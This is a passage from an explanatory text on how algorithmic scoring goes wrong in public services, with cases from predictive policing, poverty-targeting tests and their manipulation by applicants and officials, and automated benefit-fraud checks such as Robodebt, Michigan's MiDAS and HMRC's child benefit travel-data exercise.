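The effect is much faster when the rates differ more and the system discards old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. The urn started with 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second, and every ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100 per cent.

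In another pair of areas, the records differed widely from estimated drug use before any feedback loop began. The area with the most records had 609 and a randomly chosen one had 7, a split of 99 per cent to 1. Based on estimated drug use, the fair split would have been 61 to 39.

### Reported crime and a correction

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose calls do not depend directly on where officers patrol. These reports weaken the loop considerably. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, B should get 66.7 per cent of patrols. A system that uses only the crimes officers discover would end up sending every patrol to B, but one that gives equal weight to the crimes residents report would settle at about 73 per cent. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in both areas, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

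As a simple correction, they propose discarding some of the discovered crimes. The more often officers visit an area, the larger the share of its discovered crimes the system drops. If officers make 90 per cent of their visits to A, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B.

If both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent and the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, she discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, which makes A look nine times worse. After the correction, the system keeps 9 crimes from each area. Crimes that residents report need no such reduction, because they do not depend on the patrols. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

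The correction changes only the system's input data, so a police force could apply it to commercial software without seeing the code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a widely used program based on the assumption that a crime, like an earthquake, makes further events nearby more likely for a while. In year-long simulations, the ordinary version's predictions varied wildly and did not settle on the right ratio of patrols. With the correction, they varied around that ratio but were still noisy. Discarding data causes some noise, and in the example above the system discards 82 of its 100 discoveries.

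These are simulations with two areas at a time, and the paper does not report a trial with real patrols. The correction also cannot make up for incidents that nobody discovered. If officers stop visiting B altogether, there are no discoveries from B to keep. A benefits agency that trains a risk score on its past fraud investigations has a similar gap, because it has no findings about people it never investigated.

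The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, s differs between the areas again. The system adjusts for how often officers visit but not for how many people they search each time, so A would still seem to have more crime than it does. To detect this, a city would need an estimate of crime that does not come from the police, such as the public health data on drug use that the Oakland simulation used.

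## Poverty scores and how applicants respond to them

Governments of poor countries often have no record of what a household lives on. Many people grow their own food or work informally, so no employer or tax office reports their income. Officials who want to give cash to the poorest households therefore have to estimate which ones qualify.

### How a proxy means test works

The usual method of scoring poverty is a proxy means test. Researchers interview a sample of households at length to measure their consumption, which is the value of everything they eat, buy and use. They also record facts that are quicker to collect, such as roof material, possessions and schooling. A regression then finds the weights that best predict consumption (the label) from these facts. Interviewers can score all other households from the quick facts alone, and the programme pays those whose predicted consumption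 is below a cut-off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula predicts daily consumption per person as $1.00, plus $0.40 for a metal roof, $0.45 for a television and $0.05 for each year the head of the household spent at school. The cut-off is $1.90. A family with a metal roof, a television and a head who spent four years at school scores $2.05 and gets nothing. If its main earner has just died, the family may be living on much less, but it still has the roof and the television. If it moves the television to a cousin's house before the interview, it scores $1.60 and qualifies.

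Leaving out a household that is truly poor is an exclusion error, and paying one that is not is an inclusion error. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor households and fills them all, it makes equal numbers of both errors. The share of poor households it reaches then equals its precision, which is the share of paid households that are poor.

### Phone data in Togo and Bangladesh

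In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people about $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. The government had no register of household living standards and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend the programme to poor rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

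The researchers first identified the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, using wealth estimates that a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images. They then surveyed phone subscribers and trained a second model to predict living standards from records of how each person used their phone. The budget covered 29 per cent of people in these cantons, so they asked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would find.

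In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested a phone-data model in southern Bangladesh, where a cash programme aimed to reach the poorest 21 per cent of households. The model used 1,578 statistics about calls, texts, movement and mobile data. They compared it with a proxy means test built from 45 facts about each household. The development-policy blog Devpolicy reports what share of the poorest each method found.

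| Share of the poorest found | Rural Togo | All of Togo, simulated | Southern Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% | about 21% |
| Poorest cantons first | 33% | 48% | – |
| Phone data | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Proxy means test | – | 63% | 52% |

In both Togo and Bangladesh, phone data found about one and a half times as many of the poorest as a lottery would. It looks like a success in Togo and a failure in Bangladesh because it was compared with different alternatives. In rural Togo the alternative was geography, which did little better than a lottery because the programme had already narrowed its search to the poorest cantons. In Bangladesh it was a proxy means test based on a new survey, which beat phone data. A proxy means test would also have beaten phone data across Togo as a whole, if the government had had the household data to run one.

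The rural Togo figures rely on an estimate of poverty, because interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, which captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The 47 per cent therefore refers to the people with the lowest scores, some of whom may not have been the poorest. The survey also covered only phone subscribers. Devpolicy puts the share of people in households without a phone at 15 per cent, and Novissi could not pay anybody who had no access to one.

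In the Bangladesh programme, phone targeting matched a simple ten-question scorecard, but the proxy means test was substantially more accurate. GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme with the government, does not make this distinction when it says that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods". Phone data is cheap, and Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many households to screen.

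Poverty models based on phone records also go out of date. In Togo, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, which removed most of the gain over geographic targeting. People's circumstances and phone habits change over time, and some people will also try to influence their score once it decides who gets money.

### Who changed the scores in Colombia

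In the 1990s Colombia began scoring households from 0, the poorest, to 100. The system, SISBEN, used a fixed formula rather than machine learning. Each score was a weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and family make-up. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data.

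In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, which did not affect benefits, showed no such gap.

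Applicants did some of the cheating. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing and lending children. But much of the evidence points to local politicians and the officials who worked for them. In one day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom had a poverty score of 31. Their records showed the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

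Across the country, the researchers found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. When the researchers recalculated everyone's score from the recorded answers, the jump at 47 was still there. Most of the cheating must therefore have involved the answers, since a final score altered on its own would not have matched them.

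Politicians had a motive because voters wanted the insurance. Before officials had the formula, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around elections. Once officials knew the formula, they could lower scores instead. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appears to have been smaller in municipalities with higher newspaper circulation or more community organisations. These are correlations and do not show which politicians cheated.

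This was an adversarial Goodhart effect. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), citing the later, published version of the Colombian study, reports that the manipulation corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. The manipulation also made the programme harder to evaluate. A regression discontinuity design, like the one used for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, assumes that people just either side of a cut-off are alike, but in Colombia many of those just below it were there because somebody had changed their scores.

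### Hidden televisions and formal jobs in Indonesia

People can respond to a score by changing what they report or by changing how they live. There is evidence of both from Indonesia. On reporting, Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. Such misreporting makes the proxy less accurate but doesn't change what families own.

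Avoiding a registered job has more serious consequences. Indonesia paid temporary cash transfers in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the later rounds, the government ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the year after those rounds, employment fell by about 2 per cent and formal employment by around 8 per cent, according to the researcher's summary of the study on Devpolicy. Recipients became less likely to move into formal work, but the number leaving it did not increase significantly.

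The researcher suggests that families near the cut-off feared losing future help if they took a registered job. This is plausible because earning more did not immediately reduce their payments. However, households may not have known how the ranking worked, and the study does not seem to have measured their fears directly. The effects were modest and short-lived. A review of seven randomised trials in six countries found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working, so the problem may lie more in how governments decide who qualifies than in the cash.

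Evidence from Uruguay fits this explanation. Eligibility there explicitly depended on registered earnings, and formal employment fell. In such cases the score does harm even if it still ranks households correctly, because some families give up work that might have made them less poor.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to change

An agency can try to predict these responses before it sets the weights. Björkegren and colleagues developed a method for this and revised it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They start from the same result as Hennessy and Goodhart, that a person will do β/c more of a behaviour than usual, where β is the behaviour's weight in the score and c measures how hard it is to change.

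An ordinary regression ignores this extra amount. The new method includes it, and chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the true value the agency wants to predict, such as income, x is how much of the behaviour the person would normally do, and α is a constant. If the behaviour is very hard to change, β/c is close to zero and the result is an ordinary regression. If it is easy to change, a large β would cause a large distortion, so the method chooses a smaller one. With several behaviours, weight moves from the ones that are easy to change to the ones that are hard.

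If c were the same for everybody, α could cancel out the gaming, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case. Gaming does damage because some people are better at it than others and overtake them.

In one simulation, which the researchers chose to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, the best predictor was also the easiest to change. Ordinary regression gave it a weight of 3.04, and the average squared error rose from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 once people responded. The new method gave it a weight of 0.50 and had an error of 1.9. Companies often respond to gaming by retraining their models on newer data, but in the simulation this took more than a thousand rounds to do about as well as the new method. When each round used only the latest data, the rule kept switching between a high weight and a low one.

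### The field experiment in Kenya

The researchers tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not what they said or wrote. The app resembled those that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan.

In the first phase, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for each text sent that week. This showed how easy each behaviour was to change. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people on average. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

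In the second phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule or one designed to account for gaming. They also randomly chose which participants saw the formula, with sliders showing how much any change in behaviour would earn.

Revealing the formula made the standard rule perform 23 per cent worse. The new rule performed only 9.3 per cent worse, according to the 2025 revision (about 8 per cent in the 2020 paper). The new rule therefore reduced the loss in performance from revealing the formula by 59 per cent, though the standard error implies a range from about 22 to 96 per cent.

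An agency might not need a long experiment to estimate how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* compares the experiment's estimates with those from a survey that asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The researchers' model predicts that revealing the formula would raise the standard income rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88. With the formula revealed, the error would be $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment and $3.64 for one based on the survey. The survey would thus achieve about four fifths of the experiment's improvement for income, but it brought no improvement for intelligence.

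The experiment is good evidence that an agency can anticipate gaming, but not that phone behaviour is a good measure of poverty. In the 2020 paper, a standard rule using three behaviours explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in income even when nobody was gaming it. The rewards were also small and changed every week. A family that could gain years of benefits would be willing to put in more effort, and somebody might sell a program that sends the texts automatically.

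The same idea applies to proxy means tests, because applicants can hide a television more easily than a roof. Aiken and colleagues did not exclude easily gamed facts from their test in Bangladesh, and they acknowledge that a real test that excluded them would probably be slightly less accurate. The 52 per cent their test achieved is therefore close to a best case.

### Secrecy and the chance to contest a score

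Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to game, and making it complex can too. In Togo, the researchers considered a simple rule of paying the people who spent least on their phones, but noted that people might learn to game it if the government used it repeatedly. Few people could work out how to qualify under a model with hundreds of inputs.

Secrecy also prevents people from finding mistakes, and in Kenya this affected what people paid for health care. The Social Health Authority, which runs the country's public health insurance, uses machine learning to predict each household's income from its answers to dozens of questions, and charges a percentage of that predicted income. The government published the formula but not the details of the questions or the survey data behind it. Reporters obtained these only after the Ombudsman pressed the authority, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How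 Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). They then built their own version of the model and found that it systematically overcharged the poorest households and undercharged the richest.

Lighthouse Reports says that the system was designed to do this from the start. Any model that explains only part of the variation in income tends to have this effect, even if nobody intends it, because its predictions are closer to the average than real incomes are. If average income is 100 and the model explains half of the variation, it will predict an average of 70 for households with an income of 40, so they will pay 75 per cent too much. It will predict an average of 130 for households with an income of 160, so they will pay too little. This matters less when a programme only ranks households to decide whom to pay, because the model can still put them in roughly the right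 order.

Publishing the formula was therefore not enough to let outsiders check the system, and it did little to help individuals. One pregnant woman who could not afford her premium appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason. In Colombia, people who say SISBEN misclassified them have taken their cases to the Constitutional Court, according to Eticas Foundation's *SISBEN welfare indexing leads to exclusionary outcomes*.

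It is also unclear whether secrecy prevents the more harmful responses. A family that doesn't know what counts might carry on as normal, or it might turn down a registered job in case it affects their score. According to Devpolicy, little is known about which is more common. Keeping the formula from the public doesn't stop insiders from manipulating scores, and in Colombia the jump in scores appeared after officials had received the formula.

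Agencies can disclose parts of a scoring system and keep the rest secret. A household can check its recorded answers without seeing the weights, and an agency can publish its error rates for rich and poor households without helping anyone to game the score. Colombia could have published how many people in each municipality had each score. Nobody could have learned how to qualify from these counts, but they would have revealed the cluster of 45,000 people who scored 31 on the same day.

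## Benefit checks based on data matches and risk scores

A family that qualifies for a benefit may stop qualifying when someone finds work or moves abroad. Agencies can't keep questioning every recipient, so they search their data for people who may no longer be entitled. Some compare two databases by a fixed rule and treat a mismatch as a probable overpayment. Others train a model on earlier investigations and check the claims to which it gives the highest risk scores.

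### Averaged income in Australia

Robodebt compared the earnings people declared to the welfare agency with those their employers reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. If they had no payslips or did not reply, the agency spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

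Suppose, with invented rules, that a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, reporting truthfully to both offices. She is entitled to the full A$600 each time she claims because she is earning nothing. But the agency averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each, which would have entitled her to only A$200. It then bills her A$5,200 that she doesn't owe, for 13 supposed overpayments of A$400.

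People who claim benefits for part of a year are likely to have uneven earnings like hers. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

Officials had good reason to know the method was unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised against it in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals threw out debts that rested on averaging alone. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, where a ruling against it would have been binding, and kept raising debts this way until late 2019.

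The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from two mothers whose sons took their own lives after being pursued by the agency for debts. The Commission also criticised the scheme for leaving people to disprove debts that the agency had never established.

### Fraud findings without staff in Michigan

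Michigan's unemployment agency automated both debts and accusations of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the money, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

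The 93 per cent error rate for which MiDAS is known covers only some of its cases. It comes from the agency's review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system made without staff involvement, 20,965 of which turned out not to involve fraud. A later, fuller review found error rates of 85 per cent for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 per cent for 22,589 findings in which staff had some part.

Staff involvement may have prevented some mistakes, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. People wrongly found to have committed fraud could still have been overpaid, because claimants and employers make honest errors. The mismatch was reasonable evidence that somebody's record was wrong but very poor evidence of an intention to deceive, and an unread questionnaire did not strengthen it.

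### British families who seemed to have left the country

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most families lose their entitlement if they move abroad, but parents rarely have to confirm anything until the child turns 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel records to try to find families who had moved. The data matching did not use machine learning, and HMRC says its staff made every decision to stop a payment.

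In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office searched airline data for those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. HMRC wrote to the rest, stopped their payments and asked for proof that they lived in the country. Of the 4,183 matches it investigated, 54 per cent involved ineligible claimants.

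When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available. HMRC decided that checking payroll records was too complicated for temporary staff and moved this step to the end of the process. By the end of October, it had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

Many families had never left, or had come back by a route the data did not cover. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like emigration. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had flown out and returned by ferry or train. Families in Northern Ireland often flew home to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and drove across the border. For travel to much of Europe, families had to complete a 14-page form with more than 70 questions to get their money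 back.

In the first results, precision (the share of flagged cases in which the problem is real) was only about 6 per cent among resolved cases. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 families, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reports 1,109 confirmed ineligible cases. More than 5,500 cases were still unresolved.

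That figure has since risen to 39 per cent. Part of the rise was a correction, because HMRC had wrongly counted cases that it assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs. Corrected figures from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), show that most of the rise came from the order in which staff closed the cases.

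| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Entitled families had good reason to reply quickly, and by mid-November HMRC had restored 5,327 payments after finding evidence of a job in Britain. Families who had really left had less reason to reply, and HMRC decided most of their cases only in January and February. Precision calculated halfway through an exercise like this will therefore probably be badly wrong.

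The final figure is also weak because it depends on how hard it was to prove entitlement. During the expansion, HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably let some ineligible families keep their payments. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not respond, some of whom may have been entitled. On the audit office's like-for-like figures, the rate fell from 54 per cent in the pilot to 38 per cent in the expansion, which could reflect easier proof as well as worse targeting.

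The evidence is clearer for Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families and found 82 ineligible, a precision of 10 per cent. The match hardly worked for this group, which the overall figure did not show.

Even at 39 per cent, about 14,400 entitled families came under investigation, and nearly all of them lost their payments for a time. An internal HMRC document described "prompting customers to contact us" as an advantage of stopping payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average to get their money back, because its performance measures tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented.

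When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it restored the payroll search as the first step, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland families who had travelled to Ireland. It also gave families a month to reply before they lost any money. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the family was ineligible, but HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 cases, so this rate may change as well. The month's notice is probably the most valuable change, because it makes a false match much less harmful to the family, however precise the matching turns out to be.

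### Bank deposits in South Africa

In South Africa, automated checks stopped people from getting a benefit in the first place. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the agency checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases to see whether they met these conditions.

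One criterion was whether an applicant had received any deposit, which was a poor proxy for income because the deposit might be a loan or money held for somebody else. The databases were full of errors and out of date, which probably made some unemployed people appear to have jobs. People could apply and appeal only online, and under the rules, the automated result was often final.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some earlier recipients may have had an income, so the fall doesn't measure how many people the checks wrongly refused. But in 2022 the grant reached fewer than a third of the roughly 18.3 million people the government had estimated were in the target group.

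Precision would not reveal this problem, because a very strict check could limit the grant to poor people and still refuse most poor applicants. To find the people wrongly refused, the agency would have to investigate a sample of rejected applications.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote about it.

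### Why rare fraud lowers precision

A check can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Let π be the share of claims with a real problem, d the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. Precision is then

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of problem claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. The share of flagged claims that are actually problem claims depends heavily on how common such claims are.

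| Problem claims per 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. As the problem becomes rarer, the check finds fewer real cases and mistakenly flags slightly more sound claims.

HMRC's pilot is a good example because it began with a random sample. Of the 200,000 families, the match correctly flagged 2,245, or 1.1 per cent, and wrongly flagged 1,938 that were entitled. Those 1,938 were only about 1 per cent of the entitled families, but nearly half of all the families flagged. Applied to all 6.9 million families, the match would wrongly flag about 67,000.

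A second, independent check can remove many false matches. The payroll search removed 527 of the 1,938 false matches before HMRC contacted anybody, which raised precision from 54 to 61 per cent. An agency that uses a risk score can also reduce false matches by raising the cut-off, though it will then usually miss more real cases.

Deliberate fraud is rarer than overpayment, since many overpayments come from mistakes or from changes that people forgot to report. A mismatch that justifies a polite letter may therefore be far too weak to justify an accusation of fraud. Michigan made the mistake of accusing people on the basis of such mismatches.

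### The Dutch childcare benefit model

A risk score can combine many facts, so it should be more precise than a check based on a single mismatch. But developers have to train it on records of earlier investigations, which can carry label bias, as records of child removals can in child protection.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government presented the system as an objective replacement for officials' discretion, but that its design penalised dual nationality and low income. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

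The model was only part of the cause. As officials and courts then applied the rules, a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials also pursued groups of families, without needing a risk score, because they used a particular childcare agency. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families for review, but it would not have reduced the amount a family had to repay over a missing receipt.

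O'Sullivan argues that the system pursued financial recovery without weighing it against due process. This criticism fits the whole operation better than the model, which only ranked applications. If investigators had looked harder at poor families and families with foreign nationality, a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing could have sent them back to the same families.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

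Few agencies seem to have looked for this problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to decide whether an application for social assistance was worth investigating, based on 15 facts about it. The city trained the model on historical data and had an enforcement officer check its results, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The model did not use sensitive facts such as nationality, but its first version still unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers then reweighted the training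 data.

A common form of reweighting counts some past cases more than others, so that both groups have the same rate of problems in the data the model learns from. Suppose, with invented figures, that the city has records of 400 past investigations of migrants and 600 of Dutch nationals. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the first group (50 per cent) and 180 of the second (30 per cent), or 38 per cent overall. To bring both groups to 38 per cent, the developer counts each migrant's case with a problem as 0.76 of a case, since 200 × 0.76 is 152, or 38 per cent of 400. Each migrant's case without a problem counts as 1.24. Among Dutch nationals, the weights are about 1.27 for cases with a problem and 0.89 for those without.

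Reweighting the old data removes the link between group and outcome, but it can't show which group really had more problems. The weights correct an error if migrants' higher rate of recorded problems came from harsher investigators, but they introduce one if part of the difference was real. A correction fitted to past applicants also may not hold for new ones.

From April to July 2023, Amsterdam tried Smart Check on live applications. The Digital Speaker reports that the model wrongly singled out Dutch nationals and women instead. According to the Pulitzer Center's account of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. Fast Feed's *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* reports that the city dropped it because of the bias and because of doubts about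 whether such a tool was proportionate.

The project failed, but the pilot served its purpose. The model had looked corrected on historical data, but the city tested it on a limited number of real applications and stopped when the results were poor. HMRC's pilot had gone well, but HMRC then expanded a different process from the one it had tested.

### Scores for Universal Credit claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, the model learned from past fraudulent requests, and it flags any request that scores above a threshold so that staff can review it.

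Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in who the model flagged. As with the Allegheny tool, these disparities alone do not prove bias, and the agency's own past findings can't establish whether the model is biased.

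It is also unclear how much fraud there is to find. The department made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) puts estimated fraud that year at between zero and £60 million, compared with £20 million to £85 million in 2021/22. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen, although the summary treats the change as a sign of better controls.

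In 2026 the department confirmed that it was also testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim's payments are correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model only selects cases, and staff make all decisions about payments. The department says it must keep some of the criteria secret to protect the benefit system.

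The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21 per cent of these reviews find a payment error, and warns that they can be stressful for people whose claims are correct. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been reviewed. They expect the scheme to reach millions of people in the coming years. At that scale, even a modest rise in the share of reviews that find an error would spare many people a pointless review. If the share rose from 21 to 30 per cent, there would be about 2.3 fruitless reviews for each error found, instead of 3.8.

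### The case for automated checks

HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2025/26, or 2 per cent of spending. For all the benefits that DWP pays, the figure was £9.9 billion, or 3.2 per cent, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter from May 2026. Overpayments of Universal Credit had fallen to 8.5 per cent of spending from a peak of 14.7 per cent in 2021/22. People who learn of an overpayment early have less to repay.

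In HMRC's pilot, about half the families picked out by the travel match were ineligible. Random checks would have found only one or two non-residents in every hundred families. Asking all 6.9 million families to prove every year that they live in Britain would inconvenience many more people than the match did. Despite its failures, the expansion identified about 9,300 ineligible families and, by HMRC's estimate, protected around £60 million.

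Staff also make mistakes when no model is involved. About half of HMRC's other child benefit enquiries find nothing wrong. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that DWP has promised to put right the cases of 26,000 carers whom it wrongly recorded as overpaid, in some cases after following its own flawed guidance. The department expects to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected.

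These are good reasons to search the data, but they do not justify acting on a match before anyone has checked it. DWP seems to accept this in its newest scheme, which requires banks to flag accounts that may break the rules on savings or time abroad. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". The protection this gives claimants will depend on whether their payments continue while staff look into the flag.

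### Evidence that a model selects better

Fraud findings depend on where investigators look, so a fair test would compare the model with the alternatives on the same pool of claims. The agency could select one batch of claims by risk score, another by the staff's usual method and a third at random, then mix them so that reviewers do not know how each claim was chosen. Otherwise, reviewers might search harder when they see a high score.

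The random batch would show how common errors are among all claims, and so whether either method finds errors more often than random selection does. It would also include people with low scores, and checking them is the only way to learn which errors the model misses. DWP already examines a random sample of claims each year to estimate fraud and error nationally, so part of this work is done.

Such a test need not be large. If staff find an error in 21 per cent of reviews and the model would raise this to 30 per cent, a test with about 360 reviews in each batch would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 25 per cent would take about 1,700 reviews in each batch. Comparing errors between nationalities or age groups would take even more, because each group makes up only part of a batch.

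The agency should compare results only after it has closed almost every case and heard the appeals, because early figures can mislead, as HMRC's December figure did. It should count honest mistakes separately from fraud, and underpayments as well as overpayments. It should also record how many entitled people lost money during the checks and for how long, because a model that found slightly more overpayments could still be the worse choice if it left more entitled families without an income while they gathered bank statements.

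## Savings and error-rate targets for agencies and contractors

An agency may have its own reasons to prefer a system that stops more payments. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save money for its budget, and HMRC counted the losses its child benefit checks prevented. In such cases, the proxy is the figure that brings money, credit or blame to the organisation running the system. Even a perfectly accurate model may then do harm, because the organisation decides how to use its output.

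### Rewards when a job has several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied contracts for workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how hard people work and which tasks they focus on.

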